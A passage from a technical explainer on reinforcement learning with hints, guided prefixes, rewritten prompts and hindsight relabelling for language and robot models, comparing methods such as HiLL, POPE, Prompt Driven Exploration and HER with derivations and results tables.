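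Let p_h be the success rate with the hint and p the rate without it. The probability of a correct response is the success rate times that response's share among the successes. So π(y|x′) = p_h · q_h(y) and π(y|x) = p · q(y), where q_h and q are the two sets of shares. Substituting these gives

ρ(y) = log(p_h/p) + log(q_h(y)/q(y)).

The first term is the same for every response. The average of the second over q_h is, by definition, the KL divergence of q_h from q. Hence

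ρ = log(p_h/p) + KL(q_h ‖ q).

A KL divergence is never negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h/p), which rearranges to

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ).

In the invoice example, A1 has a probability of 0.05 under x′ and 0.04 under x, so its reliance is log 1.25 ≈ 0.22. A2 has probabilities of 0.25 and 0.01, so its reliance is log 25 ≈ 3.22. Under x′, one in six successes is an A1 and the rest are A2s, so the average reliance is about 2.72. Of this, log 6 ≈ 1.79 comes from the higher success rate under x′ and 0.93 from the shift towards A2. The bound on the success rate under x is 0.30 · exp(−2.72) ≈ 0.020, and the true rate is 0.05. The shift towards A2 accounts for this whole gap, which is a factor of exp(0.93) ≈ 2.5.

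### Training a model to write hints

Xia and colleagues use reliance to train a second model, the hint-writer, alongside the one that solves the problems. Their method, HiLL, goes through these steps:

1. When all eight plain attempts fail, the hint-writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints.
2. The solver produces eight responses with each valid hint. A hint that gives away the answer or a key calculation is invalid and scores −0.2.
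3. Every other hint scores [1 − p_h⁸ − (1 − p_h)⁸] · exp(−max(ρ̂, 0)/0.3), where ρ̂ is the average reliance per token.
4. The responses to the best hint replace the failed group, and the solver's update credits them to the hinted prompt. The hint-writer gets a GRPO update of its own from the four scores.

The bracket in the score is the chance of a usable group, and the exponential is the *transfer weight*. One training problem is to find the path of the point where two moving lines cross. HiLL's hint was to express the crossing point through a parameter and then eliminate the parameter, and the solver's success rate was 0.13. A hint-writer trained without the transfer weight set up the coordinates and equations, and the solver's success rate was 0.38. If these rates are one and three successes in eight, the brackets are 0.66 and 0.98. HiLL's vaguer hint then scores higher only if its reliance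 per token is lower by at least 0.12.

The table gives average accuracy without hints, in percent. Xia and colleagues took the figures for GRPO and SAGE from the SAGE experiments.

| Method | Llama 3B, mathematics | Llama 3B, other subjects | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
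| SAGE | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without the transfer weight | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

Without the transfer weight, HiLL's trained hint-writer did about as well as SAGE in mathematics. Most of HiLL's lead over SAGE there comes from the weight, which added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen2.5. The comparison between HiLL with and without the weight is also the fairest in the table, because both versions try four hints per failed problem. A HiLL training step took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen2.5, so part of HiLL's lead over GRPO may come from the additional samples.

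Without the transfer weight, reliance climbed steadily during training, and the hints were longer and contained more formulas. Introducing the hint with a phrase like "Here is a hint to help you" also raised reliance, because the solver then wrote things like "Given the hint", much as A2 cites its instruction. HiLL instead adds the hint after the problem without an introduction.

### What a low reliance guarantees

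The bound is correct, but it concerns the model before the update. The current model's plain success rate p is the same for every hint, so choosing a hint with low reliance can't raise it. The bound would hold even for a model with separate parameters for every prompt, although training that model on hinted samples wouldn't improve its answers to users' plain prompts. By contrast, in the shared-logit version of the invoice example, the update carries over in full even though reliance is high.

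The identity implies that two hints that work equally well on the same problem differ in reliance only through the KL term, so the transfer weight favours the hint whose successes look more like the model's own. This seems sensible, and it works against answers like A2. But the weight also penalises a hint for raising the success rate more than another hint does. A hint that raises success from 0.1% to 40% has a reliance of at least 6, even if every success is one the model might have written without it.

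Dividing by length stops long responses from dominating, but the bound no longer applies to the result, and a leak that affects only a few tokens barely changes it. For example, suppose a hint makes the final number in a 500-token response about 150 times as likely. This adds 5 to the response's total reliance but only 0.01 to its reliance per token, so the transfer weight falls by about 3%.

A hint that Xia and colleagues present as conceptual shows that this can happen. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint refers to a critical triangle and "a result just above 25", and the diagonal is exactly 25. The hint passed the check for leaked answers, but a solver could use it to round down to the right number after faulty reasoning.

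The gain from the transfer weight is therefore evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that reliance is the cause. The weight also made the hints shorter and less explicit, and less explicit hints might help simply because they leave the solver more to do.

### Why practice with a hint can help without it

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, tested transfer most directly, by leaving the plain prompts out of training. They trained on prompts containing the problem and the opening of a correct solution, and updated the model only on what it wrote after that opening. Success rose first for openings slightly shorter than those in training, then for still shorter ones, and finally for the problem alone. When training used only very long openings, the improvement was slower but still measurable after 800 steps. They call this transfer *back-generalisation* and point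 out that it could not occur in a model with separate parameters for each prompt.

It also depends on how closely the added text relates to the task. In another experiment, the prompt contained one hard problem with its solution and asked the model to solve a second that can be solved with the same strategy. After training, the model solved the second problem within four attempts 63% of the time, and the first, which it had only seen as context, 60%. Training on the second problem alone got it to 18%. When the two problems were unrelated, the extra text brought no such benefit.

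Setlur and colleagues prove that if such prompts are added to ordinary training, any policy that is best on the combined set is also best on the plain problems. The proof requires that the openings come from correct solutions and that some policy the model can represent would produce those solutions in full. It also requires plain problems in the training set, because a model that could finish every solution but never begin one would do perfectly on the prefixed problems while failing the plain ones users send. The theorem therefore doesn't explain back-generalisation, as they acknowledge.

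In *POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration), Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) train on equal numbers of plain and guided prompts and credit each response to the prompt that produced it. Each guided prompt includes the opening of a human solution, cut to the shortest of several tried lengths from which the model succeeds at least once. They explain that guided practice teaches the model to finish from promising intermediate points, so a plain attempt only has to reach one of them. Reasoning models make this easier because they keep revisiting earlier steps. When a guided response rederives part of the opening, it passes through points that a plain response might also reach, and the model learns how to continue from there.

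To test this, they told the model to carry on without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the opening. Performance with guidance improved, and performance without it got worse. The new instruction changed more than the amount of backtracking, but the two effects went in opposite directions, as the account predicts. The result also shows that success under x′ can be a misleading measure of progress under x.

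Setlur and colleagues think that joining up solutions in this way is only part of the explanation. They trained a model on openings that often mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which turned out to be a poor strategy for the problem. The model gradually replaced it with another theorem, which fewer than 2% of its responses had used at the start. The same change appeared early in its responses to the plain problem, at points that training had never covered. This suggests that the two prompts share internal representations, so what the model learns about a strategy under one also applies under the other. The two explanations are compatible, and Qu and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee for theirs.

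POPE's practical gains were largest when training also included easy problems. The table shows success on 256 hard training problems, which the model had failed in all 128 attempts before training.

| Training set | One attempt, no guidance in training | One attempt, POPE | Sixteen attempts, no guidance in training | Sixteen attempts, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
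| With 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| With 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

Easy problems already earn rewards, so they tend to dominate the updates and stall progress on the hard ones. Guidance lets the hard problems earn rewards too. The benefit was smaller on new competition problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the training mix, POPE raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.0% to 40.5% on one competition and left it almost unchanged on another.

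### When the gain stays with the hint

Other experiments found much less transfer. *LANG* (2026) tested a method that adds a fixed portion of a worked solution to training prompts for reasoning in several languages. The method earned more reward in training than plain GRPO but did worse in tests without hints. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, a model that always trained with full hints scored 95.2% when given a correct hint with the question, but only 33.6% without one. The paper's own method, which credits the plain prompt, scored 93.8% with a correct hint and 38.4% without one.

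In all of these failures, the hint was always present or revealed a fixed amount. SAGE and HiLL give hints only after plain attempts have failed, and POPE trains on a plain copy of every guided problem. Nath and colleagues' weighted method also collapsed when every response came with a hint, even though it credited the plain prompt. Much of the danger may therefore come from hinting too often, whichever prompt gets the credit. The back-generalisation experiment succeeded with prefixed problems alone, so plain practice isn't strictly necessary, but it measured progress on the training problems themselves.

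Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, blame the content of the hints. Training with partial solutions raised rewards quickly, but accuracy on a mathematics test stagnated. Their method, HINT, gives one sentence of strategic advice, ideally under 20 words, and only after every plain attempt has failed. It also shrinks the update for a group when many token ratios fall outside the clipping range or when the remaining ones vary widely. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9% with GRPO, 42.1% with the short hints, and 42.9% with both the short hints and the smaller updates. Accuracy at first rose more slowly than with GRPO, and rose faster only after about 100 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to the model needing time to learn to use the hints. The delay isn't evidence against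 crediting the hinted prompt, because HINT computes its gradient for the original question. But it does mean that someone running a short trial could reject a hinting method that would have done better with longer training.

Transfer from the hinted to the plain version of a problem is also different from transfer to new problems. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, separated the two by training a model on 64 programming problems and testing it on increasingly distant variants. The model solved about 60% of the original problems after 60 to 70 steps when the training prompts included pseudocode or the key idea, and after 170 steps with plain GRPO. At that level, the model trained with hints did about as well as the one trained with plain GRPO when the same problems required a different programming language or came with a new story, but it did worse on other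 problems, whether or not they called for the same type of algorithm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the hints tied the learning to the particular training problems. But the plain GRPO model had also trained for more than twice as many steps, which may explain some of its advantage on distant problems.

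## Credit both prompts, and a direct comparison of the rules

A trainer who credits only the exploration prompt has to rely on the gains carrying over to the user's prompt. Jiang and colleagues' method, Prompt Driven Exploration, instead uses each attempt to train the model on both prompts. It is for robot models that produce movements from camera images and a written instruction.

### Rewriting an instruction that failed

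The method starts with a search for better instructions, during which the robot model's parameters stay fixed:

1. The robot attempts the task under the current instructions.
2. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, receives frames from the videos. It describes in one sentence what the robot did under each instruction and where it failed, and writes five new instructions.
3. The robot tries each new instruction ten times. Any instruction that succeeds at least once joins a pool. The others stay in the record as examples of what does not work.
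4. After ten rounds, the pool is final and reinforcement learning begins.

Because the reward depends only on the task, even an odd instruction can enter the pool. In the microwave task, where the robot kept picking up a mug, three separate searches each found 9 to 12 working instructions within 84 attempts. Some named the movement ("push the microwave door closed"). Others left out the word "microwave", which seemed to trigger the mug routine, and asked for "the black appliance door on the left". A third kind told the robot to avoid other objects.

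Each of these instructions worked less than 40% of the time, according to an earlier version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, so rewording alone did not solve the task. Reinforcement learning with the pool then raised success under the user's own prompt from 0% to nearly 100% in 100 steps, while ordinary training, which explores by adding noise to the movements, reached about 10%. The model trained with the pool also succeeded 95.2% of the time under five paraphrases it had never seen.

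For a suite of ten tasks, the search adds only 0.4% to the number of simulated steps and about half an hour to a three-day run.

### One update for two prompts

Jiang and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which multiplies each advantage by a ratio: the current probability of an action divided by its probability when the robot took it. They replace the current log probability with an average over the two prompts,

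ℓ = ½ log π(a|x) + ½ log π(a|x′),

and use the ratio exp(ℓ − log π_old(a|x′)), where a is the action and π_old is the model that made the attempt. The gradient of ℓ is half of ∇ log π(a|x) plus half of ∇ log π(a|x′), so one advantage raises or lowers the action's probability under both prompts. If the attempt came from the user's prompt in the first place, the two halves are the same and the update is ordinary PPO.

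Before the parameters have changed, the ratio equals √(π(a|x)/π(a|x′)), the square root of the importance weight. Suppose an action is a hundred times less likely under x than under x′. The full weight shrinks its update to a hundredth, the mixed ratio shrinks it to a tenth, and using no weight leaves it unchanged. The mixed ratio gives up the guarantee that comes with the full weight. The product √π(a|x)·√π(a|x′) does not generally sum to 1 over all actions, and Jiang and colleagues note that the result is not an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient for either prompt.

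The table shows the size of the bias in the invoice example. It gives the average change to the logits of x when the trainer grades on x and subtracts a baseline of 0.30. A is the correct total in euros, B is the correct total in dollars, and C is a wrong total.

| Update to x | A | B | C | Angle from the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | +0.0475 | −0.0025 | −0.045 | 0° |
| Samples from x′, no weight | +0.21 | −0.15 | −0.06 | 41° |
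| Mixed, no clipping | +0.045 | −0.021 | −0.024 | 26° |
| Mixed, clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 | +0.044 | +0.001 | −0.045 | 4° |

The mixed update still penalizes the dollar answer, which is mainly a mistake made under x′, too much, though much less than the unweighted update does. Clipping removes most of the remaining error. The mixed ratio can be outside the clipping limits before the model has changed, and PPO skips a failure whose ratio is below 0.8. Here that means any failure less than 64% as likely under x as under x′, so the update skips the mistakes typical of the exploration prompt. With the full weight, the cutoff would be 80%.

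The close match in size is a coincidence of these numbers, and it comes with a worse update under x′. B is the most common failure under x′, and the true gradient would lower its logit there by 0.15, but the clipped mixed update raises it by 0.01. This may not matter to a trainer who will discard x′ after training, but x′ has to keep producing successes until training ends.

### What the variance bound covers

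Jiang and colleagues justify the square root with a short calculation. Let d be the importance weight. Its average over samples from x′ is 1, so the average of (√d)² is also 1, and the variance of √d is

1 − BC², where BC = Σ √(π(y|x) · π(y|x′)).

BC is the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The variance of the multiplier therefore never exceeds 1 at the start of an update, however different the prompts are. In the invoice example, BC is 0.70, so the variance is about 0.50, compared with 3.06 for the full weight.

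Dividing each variance by the square of the multiplier's average makes the comparison fairer, because a multiplier that is almost always close to zero also has a small variance. The average of √d is BC, which falls as the two distributions move apart. After this division, the mixed ratio scores 1.0 in the invoice example and the full weight still scores 3.06. For the 200-token response whose odds changed from 50–50 to 61–39 at every token, the mixed ratio would score about 11 and the full weight about 20,000 if the trainer used one ratio for the whole response. Jiang and colleagues use a separate ratio for each action, which avoids multiplying ratios together. Like token weights, however, these ratios do not correct for the situations the robot reached through earlier actions under x′.

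They also point out that the bound covers only the multiplier, not the whole gradient. In the invoice example, with a baseline of 0.30 and no clipping, the mixed ratio makes the update to x slightly noisier, with a variance of 0.0097 compared with 0.0090 for the full weight. Most of the variance with the full weight comes from C, but the large weight does little harm because the model already gives C 90% of the time under x, which makes ∇ log π(C|x) small.

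### Moving back to the user's prompt

The method also changes how often the robot practises with each prompt. The trainer keeps a running average of success under the user's prompt, in which the latest batch counts for 30%. The share of attempts that use the user's prompt is this average divided by 0.5, with a minimum of 5% and a maximum of 100%. At an average success of 20%, the robot uses the user's prompt in 40% of its attempts and prompts drawn at random from the pool in the rest. Once the average reaches 50%, every attempt uses the user's prompt and training is ordinary PPO. The bias of the mixed update is therefore temporary for any task on which the robot reaches that level. In a test on one suite, this schedule gave higher training success than a fixed mix of the same prompts.

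The schedule makes it harder to interpret the fall in KL divergence, from about 1.2 to 0.3, between the robot's behaviour under the two prompts. Each figure is an average over a whole batch, including attempts under the user's prompt, for which the divergence is zero. If the share of exploratory attempts dropped from 90% to 40%, the average would fall by 56% with no change in the model. Some of the fall probably does come from the robot behaving more similarly under the two prompts, as one would hope from an update that trains both on the same actions, but the batch averages cannot show how much.

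### The three rules side by side

To compare the ways of crediting an exploratory attempt, Jiang and colleagues tested each one on ten simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the objects, positions or goals in familiar robot tasks. They kept the rest of the method the same and measured success after 120 training steps.

| Prompt that the update credits | Success during training |
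|---|---|
| Both | 59.6% |
| The user's prompt only | 49.6% |
| The prompt that produced the attempt | 45.0% |

This is the most direct comparison of the rules so far, and it favours crediting both prompts, but it is small. The score is an average over ten tasks, so a single task going from never solved to always solved would raise it by ten points. The paper gives no error bars for the three rules. Changing the schedule's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 moved the score from 59.6% to 63.7%, a difference Jiang and colleagues regard as within the noise.

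The larger problem is that success during training counts attempts under whichever prompts the schedule selected, but users will send only one of those prompts. No corresponding figures exist for the three rules under the user's prompt alone.

It is surprising that the third rule ranks last on this measure. Crediting the prompt that produced the attempt is the on-policy rule, so it directly optimises success under the prompts in the training mix. The schedule may lower its score, because once the user's prompt succeeds occasionally, more attempts use that prompt, and a model that lags under it then gets a lower training score.

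Jiang and colleagues gave a different explanation in the earlier version of the paper, which they later dropped. They wrote that crediting only the user's prompt is slow because rewards are rare early on, and that crediting only the exploration prompt levels off because it never trains the user's prompt. This explanation fits the set-up poorly. Training starts with the same model and the same pool under all three rules, so early rewards should be equally common. The on-policy rule also does train the user's prompt whenever an attempt comes from it.

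It is also unclear which rule produced the 49.6%. The description of that version specifies gradients under the user's prompt but not which prompt was used in the ratio's denominator. If it was x′, the version would be the weighted rule, applied action by action, and if it was x, the version would be the unweighted rule.

Crediting only the user's prompt can work if the trainer weakens the update another way. In *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add one noisy embedding vector to the end of a mathematics prompt for four of every 16 samples, and credit the clean prompt without an importance weight. To limit harm from the mismatch, they keep only the noisy samples with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and multiply those advantages by a constant no greater than 1. Average accuracy rose from 58.9% with GRPO to 61.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from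 64.9% to 65.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. They did not try crediting both prompts. Their constant scales all the noisy samples they keep equally, whereas the square root weakens the update more for responses that are less likely under the user's prompt.

### Success under the user's prompt

A second ablation on the same ten tasks trained the model only with the single best instruction from the search. Its success rate during training was 65.4%, higher than the full method's 59.6%. Under the user's prompt, it succeeded in only 39.6% of attempts, while the full method reached 63.8%. Training success was misleading here because a skill practised under one wording transferred badly to another wording of the same task. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions differ in both the set of prompts and the schedule, so we cannot tell from the 24-point gap which prompt to credit.

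A developer who controls the deployed system could avoid the transfer problem by keeping the better instruction in use. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does something similar. Its robot explores under six learned tokens, each standing for a style of movement, and a small network learns to use the first camera image and the instruction to choose a token. The network stays in place after training, so the model never has to work without the token. For such a system, it is correct to credit the prompt that produced the attempt. On the standard LIBERO tasks, this method raised average success from 96.8% to 98.2%.

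Jiang and colleagues evaluated three robot models under the user's prompt on the full LIBERO-PRO benchmark. The figures are averages over 100 or 120 tasks.

| Model | Credit for exploratory attempts | Ordinary PPO | Prompt Driven Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Both prompts | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| π0 | Both prompts | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| GR00T | Exploration prompt only | 59.7% | 65.3% |

GR00T gained the most, although its update never credited an exploratory attempt to the user's prompt. Better instructions and the schedule can evidently produce much of the improvement without the mixed update. In the earlier version, Jiang and colleagues say they chose the update rule separately for each model, so they do not present crediting both prompts as best for every model.

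Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Of the 49 tasks on which GR00T initially never succeeded, it still never succeeded on 38 after training with the new method and on 40 after ordinary PPO. The new method solved five tasks on which PPO never succeeded, all at least 80% of the time, but failed completely on two that PPO solved 92% and 56% of the time. These reversals suggest that luck in early exploration still determines the outcome on many tasks.

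For π0.5, the strongest alternative combined a learned source of movement noise with a bonus for randomness and reached 60.6%. A reward for reaching unfamiliar states gave 55.5%, less than ordinary PPO. In *Venture*, Yardımcı (2026) tried a similar reward on another robot model and saw no gain on unsolved tasks in a first pair of runs.

### A trial on a real robot

Failed exploration on a real robot wastes time. Jiang and colleagues first trained a robot arm on ten tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. They then gave it 128 practice attempts on each of three tasks and tested it 20 times per task.

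| Task | Before practice | Ordinary PPO | Prompt Driven Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green container on the bottom rack | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| Tape in the top drawer | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Green container in the bowl | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 45% |

The rewritten instructions made only small changes. One added the colour of the bowl, and another told the arm to move higher, which kept it from hitting the drawer.

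The new method succeeded in 27 of 60 test attempts and ordinary PPO in 12, a gap too large for chance in testing alone to explain. Chance in training is harder to rule out because there were so few practice attempts. The earlier version gave averages of 20%, 25% and 55%, so its advantage over PPO was similar. The trial compares the whole method with ordinary training and does not test the mixed update separately.

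### Programming and mathematics

With language models, the method improved accuracy early in training but not by the end. On programming problems, the model read ten of its own solutions, without their scores, and rewrote the problem's prompt. After one batch of training, accuracy on new problems under the plain prompt was 42.4%, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. After four batches, it was 54.6%, compared with 41.3%. Ordinary training caught up at around the eighth batch and finished ahead.

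In mathematics, Jiang and colleagues trained and tested a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 30 competition problems. After the first of three rounds, accuracy was 48.9% with the method and 45.8% with GRPO, and both ended at 53.3%. The model could solve many of the problems at the start, so an exploration prompt was less necessary than it would be for a robot that never succeeds.

The mathematics experiment also used a different mixture. It averaged the two probabilities instead of their logarithms, which makes the ratio

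½ · [π(a|x) + π(a|x′)] / π_old(a|x′).

At the start of an update, the gradient of this ratio is half the importance weight times ∇ log π(a|x), plus half of ∇ log π(a|x′). For a response consisting of a single choice, and without clipping, this is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average success rate under the two prompts. But it restores the full importance weight for the user's prompt, so if a token is 100 times less likely without the added words, its usual gradient under x is multiplied by 1/200, compared with 1/20 in the robot version.

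## Relabel the sample with the request it did answer

The rules so far all grade a sample on the user's request, so a failed sample can at best show the model what to avoid. With *relabelling*, the trainer replaces the user's request with one that the failed sample does fulfil, then trains the model on the new pair. In the invoice example, the correct total in dollars fails the user who asked for euros, but it correctly answers "give the total in dollars".

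Relabeling is appealing because almost every sample succeeds at something. The sample and its new request are also a consistent pair, because the trainer grades and credits the same request. But the trainer doesn't credit the user's prompt, so the user benefits only if the model applies what it learned to that prompt. The same is true when a trainer credits the hinted prompt.

### A puck that stopped in the wrong place

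The best-known version comes from robotics. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player who misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. One of their tasks is similar: a simulated robot arm has to hit a puck so that it slides to a target out of the arm's reach. Their method, HER, works as follows:

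1. The trainer picks a target, and the arm hits the puck, with some random noise in its movements. Suppose the puck stops 30 cm too far to the right.
2. The trainer stores every step of the attempt together with the original target. Each step with the puck away from the target earns −1, so this copy contains only failures.
3. The trainer picks a position that the puck did reach, such as its final one, and computes the rewards again as if that had been the target. The last step now earns 0, which counts as success.
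4. The trainer stores this second copy next to the first and trains the model on a random mixture of both.

HER needs no importance weight because it uses *Q-learning*. This estimates a value Q(s, a, g) for taking action a in state s when the goal is g. After seeing the next state s′, the trainer moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g),

where r is the reward, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This target depends on what follows from the action. It doesn't matter which goal the arm was pursuing when it took the action, since the puck slides the same way in either case.

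The arm learned all three tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up a box) almost perfectly with HER, and none of them without it. In a puzzle where the model must turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, ordinary Q-learning solved strings of up to 13 bits, and HER solved strings of up to 50.

### From positions to instructions

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) brought the idea to language models. Its method replaces the instruction instead of a target position, so training can use failures as well as successes. The method beat its baselines on tasks from BigBench, a collection of language tests.

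Relabelling is harder for language models in one respect, because someone or something has to write the new request. When a robot pushes a puck, its trainer can read the new goal from the puck's position. The simplest method for language uses two fixed requests, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, so a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem becomes a correct response to "give a wrong answer to this problem". More detailed labels require a description of what the response did, and if the description is inaccurate, the model learns to answer that request badly.

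### How a lucky action comes to look reliable

Suppose a robot can reach goal G by a risky shortcut, which works one time in ten, or by a safe route, which works nine times in ten. When either fails, the robot gets stuck at another place, H. The trainer records 100 attempts at each route and relabels each attempt with the place where the robot ended up.

| | Attempts | Labelled G | Labelled H | Success rate in the data for G | True success rate |
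|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky shortcut | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100% | 10% |
| Safe route | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90% |

Relabelling counts the failures as successes at reaching H, so the data for G contain no failures. If the shortcut is also faster, Q-learning will prefer it. For example, if γ is 0.98, the reward on arrival is 1, and the shortcut takes 5 steps and the safe route 20, the relabelled data give the shortcut a value of 0.90 and the safe route 0.67. The true values are 0.09 and 0.60.

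HER reduces this error by also keeping each attempt labelled with its original goal. If every attempt aimed at G and the trainer adds four relabelled copies of each, the shortcut's apparent success rate falls to 36%. But if only one attempt in a hundred aimed at G, the rate is 98%, because most of the data for G comes from relabelled attempts at other goals.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, use a more extreme case, adding an action that sends the robot to a random place and freezes it there. Wherever the robot lands, relabelling makes the jump look like a good way to get there. They prove that HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment HER learned to take it every time.

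Imitation, the usual way to train a language model on relabelled pairs, fails in a different way. It copies actions in proportion to how often they appear under a label, and in the table the safe route appears under G nine times as often as the shortcut. That preference is sensible, but it depends on the robot having tried both routes equally often. If the model retrains on fresh relabelled data after every round, and more than eight in nine attempts pursue other goals for which the shortcut is the right choice, the few lucky arrivals at G come to outnumber the deliberate ones. The model then ends up always taking the shortcut to G.

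### When the bias disappears

Blier and Ollivier also prove that HER is unbiased in a deterministic environment, where the state and the action determine the next state. They further assume that the robot can get from any state to any other and that exploration gives every action a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, the average HER update is an exact gradient step towards the Q-learning target, and it leaves the true values unchanged once the model has learned them.

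The proof depends on what the label reveals about the outcome. In the table, we can infer from an attempt's label G that the shortcut worked, which nobody could have known beforehand. When the action determines the outcome, the label adds no information about it.

Plain text generation is deterministic in this sense. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. Sampling only randomizes the choice of token, so the transitions are still deterministic. If a reliable checker finds that a response fulfils a request, the same response will fulfil it every time.

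But text generation doesn't meet the reachability condition, because a model can't erase what it has written. Once a response has ended with a total in dollars, the model can't change it to euros. Relabelling never produces an example of a request that has become impossible to fulfil, so the trainer should also keep the failures with their original requests.

Language agents' environments are often not deterministic either. Suppose an agent sends an order to a server that fails nine times in ten, and this time the order goes through. Relabelling the attempt as "place this order" makes one call to the server look sufficient. Similarly, if an agent correctly guesses something it couldn't see, relabelling that attempt makes guessing look sufficient.

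The theorem covers updates that look one step ahead. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) studies updates that add up the rewards of several recorded steps before estimating the rest. These updates are biased even in a deterministic environment, because the robot chose the later steps while pursuing its old goal. Some of this bias is useful, because if the recorded steps reach the new goal faster than the current policy would, they reveal a better route sooner. Wu and Chen therefore favour the higher estimates and limit the harmful bias, which let them use ten recorded steps at a time.

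### Two corrections for two different biases

Lanka and Wu (2018) made an early attempt at a correction in *ARCHER*, based on a different diagnosis. They object that HER relabels an action without accounting for whether the model would have taken it under the new goal. They try to make such actions more likely by giving relabelled steps higher rewards than real ones. For example, if a step that doesn't reach the goal normally gets a reward of −1, its relabelled copy might get −0.5.

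This sped up learning on two simulated tasks, reaching for a point with an arm and flicking a spinner to a target. Making the relabelled rewards lower than the real ones slowed learning. In some experiments, plain HER eventually caught up.

This result doesn't show that ARCHER removes the bias towards risky actions. Blier and Ollivier class robot simulators of this kind as deterministic environments, where that bias doesn't arise. In the example with the shortcut, higher rewards for relabelled successes would inflate the shortcut's value further. Lanka and Wu's objection applies better to policy gradients, which do depend on how likely the model was to take an action.

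*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) addresses the risky actions. It calls the problem survivorship bias, because the data for a goal include only the attempts that reached it. The method mixes in goals drawn at random, which brings failures back into the data. It weights each example by the true probability of its next state divided by that state's frequency in the mixture.

Suppose a tenth of the shortcut's examples for G have randomly drawn labels and the rest are relabelled successes, so 91% of the examples are successes. Each success gets a weight of 0.1/0.91, or about 0.11, and each failure gets a weight of 0.9/0.09, or 10. These weights bring the success rate back to the correct 10%. In practice, a second output of the network has to learn the probabilities used to compute the weights.

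Such large weights make training noisy, so Schramm and colleagues restrict them to a range, and about 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. In the example, those limits would leave the estimate at 86%. The method may work despite this because its value network receives two goals, the one the robot pursues and the one that determines the reward, and relabelling changes only the second. When the robot acts, the two goals are the same. In a continuous space of goals, relabelling almost never makes them match, so the estimates that guide the robot come mainly from unaltered data.

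The experiments support the correction. At a simulated traffic light, HER learned to run the red light, while USHER learned to wait. A robot throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On a real wheeled robot whose path was sometimes blocked, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4, but that is too few trials to prove much. USHER also matched HER on three deterministic robot-arm tasks, but it needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

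### Do hindsight policy gradients share the bias?

Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, bring relabelling to the kind of update that language models usually get. An attempt made for goal g′ also contributes to the gradient for every other goal g, multiplied by

Π π(aₜ|sₜ, g) / π(aₜ|sₜ, g′).

This is the usual importance weight, with the new goal in the numerator. They also prove that a version with Precup and colleagues' per-decision weights is unbiased. The proof doesn't require a deterministic environment.

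The estimator in the theorem does not share HER's bias, although Blier and Ollivier write, without proof, that hindsight policy gradients suffer from a similar one. If 10 of 100 attempts at the shortcut reach G, the other 90 earn a reward of zero for G, but the trainer still includes them in the average, so the estimated success rate is 10%. HER is biased because it averages only over the attempts labeled G.

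The experiments, however, used altered versions of the estimator. The unbiased one made training unstable, so Rauber and colleagues divided the weights by their sum, which introduces a bias that vanishes as the number of attempts grows. They sometimes used only a few of the goals an attempt had reached. One version also applied its baseline only to reached goals, which brings back a form of survivorship bias. With a baseline of 0.5, the shortcut's advantage for G should average −0.40 per attempt, but it averages +0.05 when failures contribute nothing. Blier and Ollivier's remark would fit this version, and its policies on the bit-flipping puzzle got worse again after reaching a good level.

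The table gives average scores over the course of training, with 16 attempts per update and no baseline.

| Task | Ordinary policy gradient | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping 16 bits | 0.00 | 7.39 |
| Finding a place in four rooms | 6.12 | 8.75 |
| Reaching a place in Ms. Pac-Man | 6.92 | 6.80 |
| Pushing a block with a robot arm | 4.42 | 13.15 |

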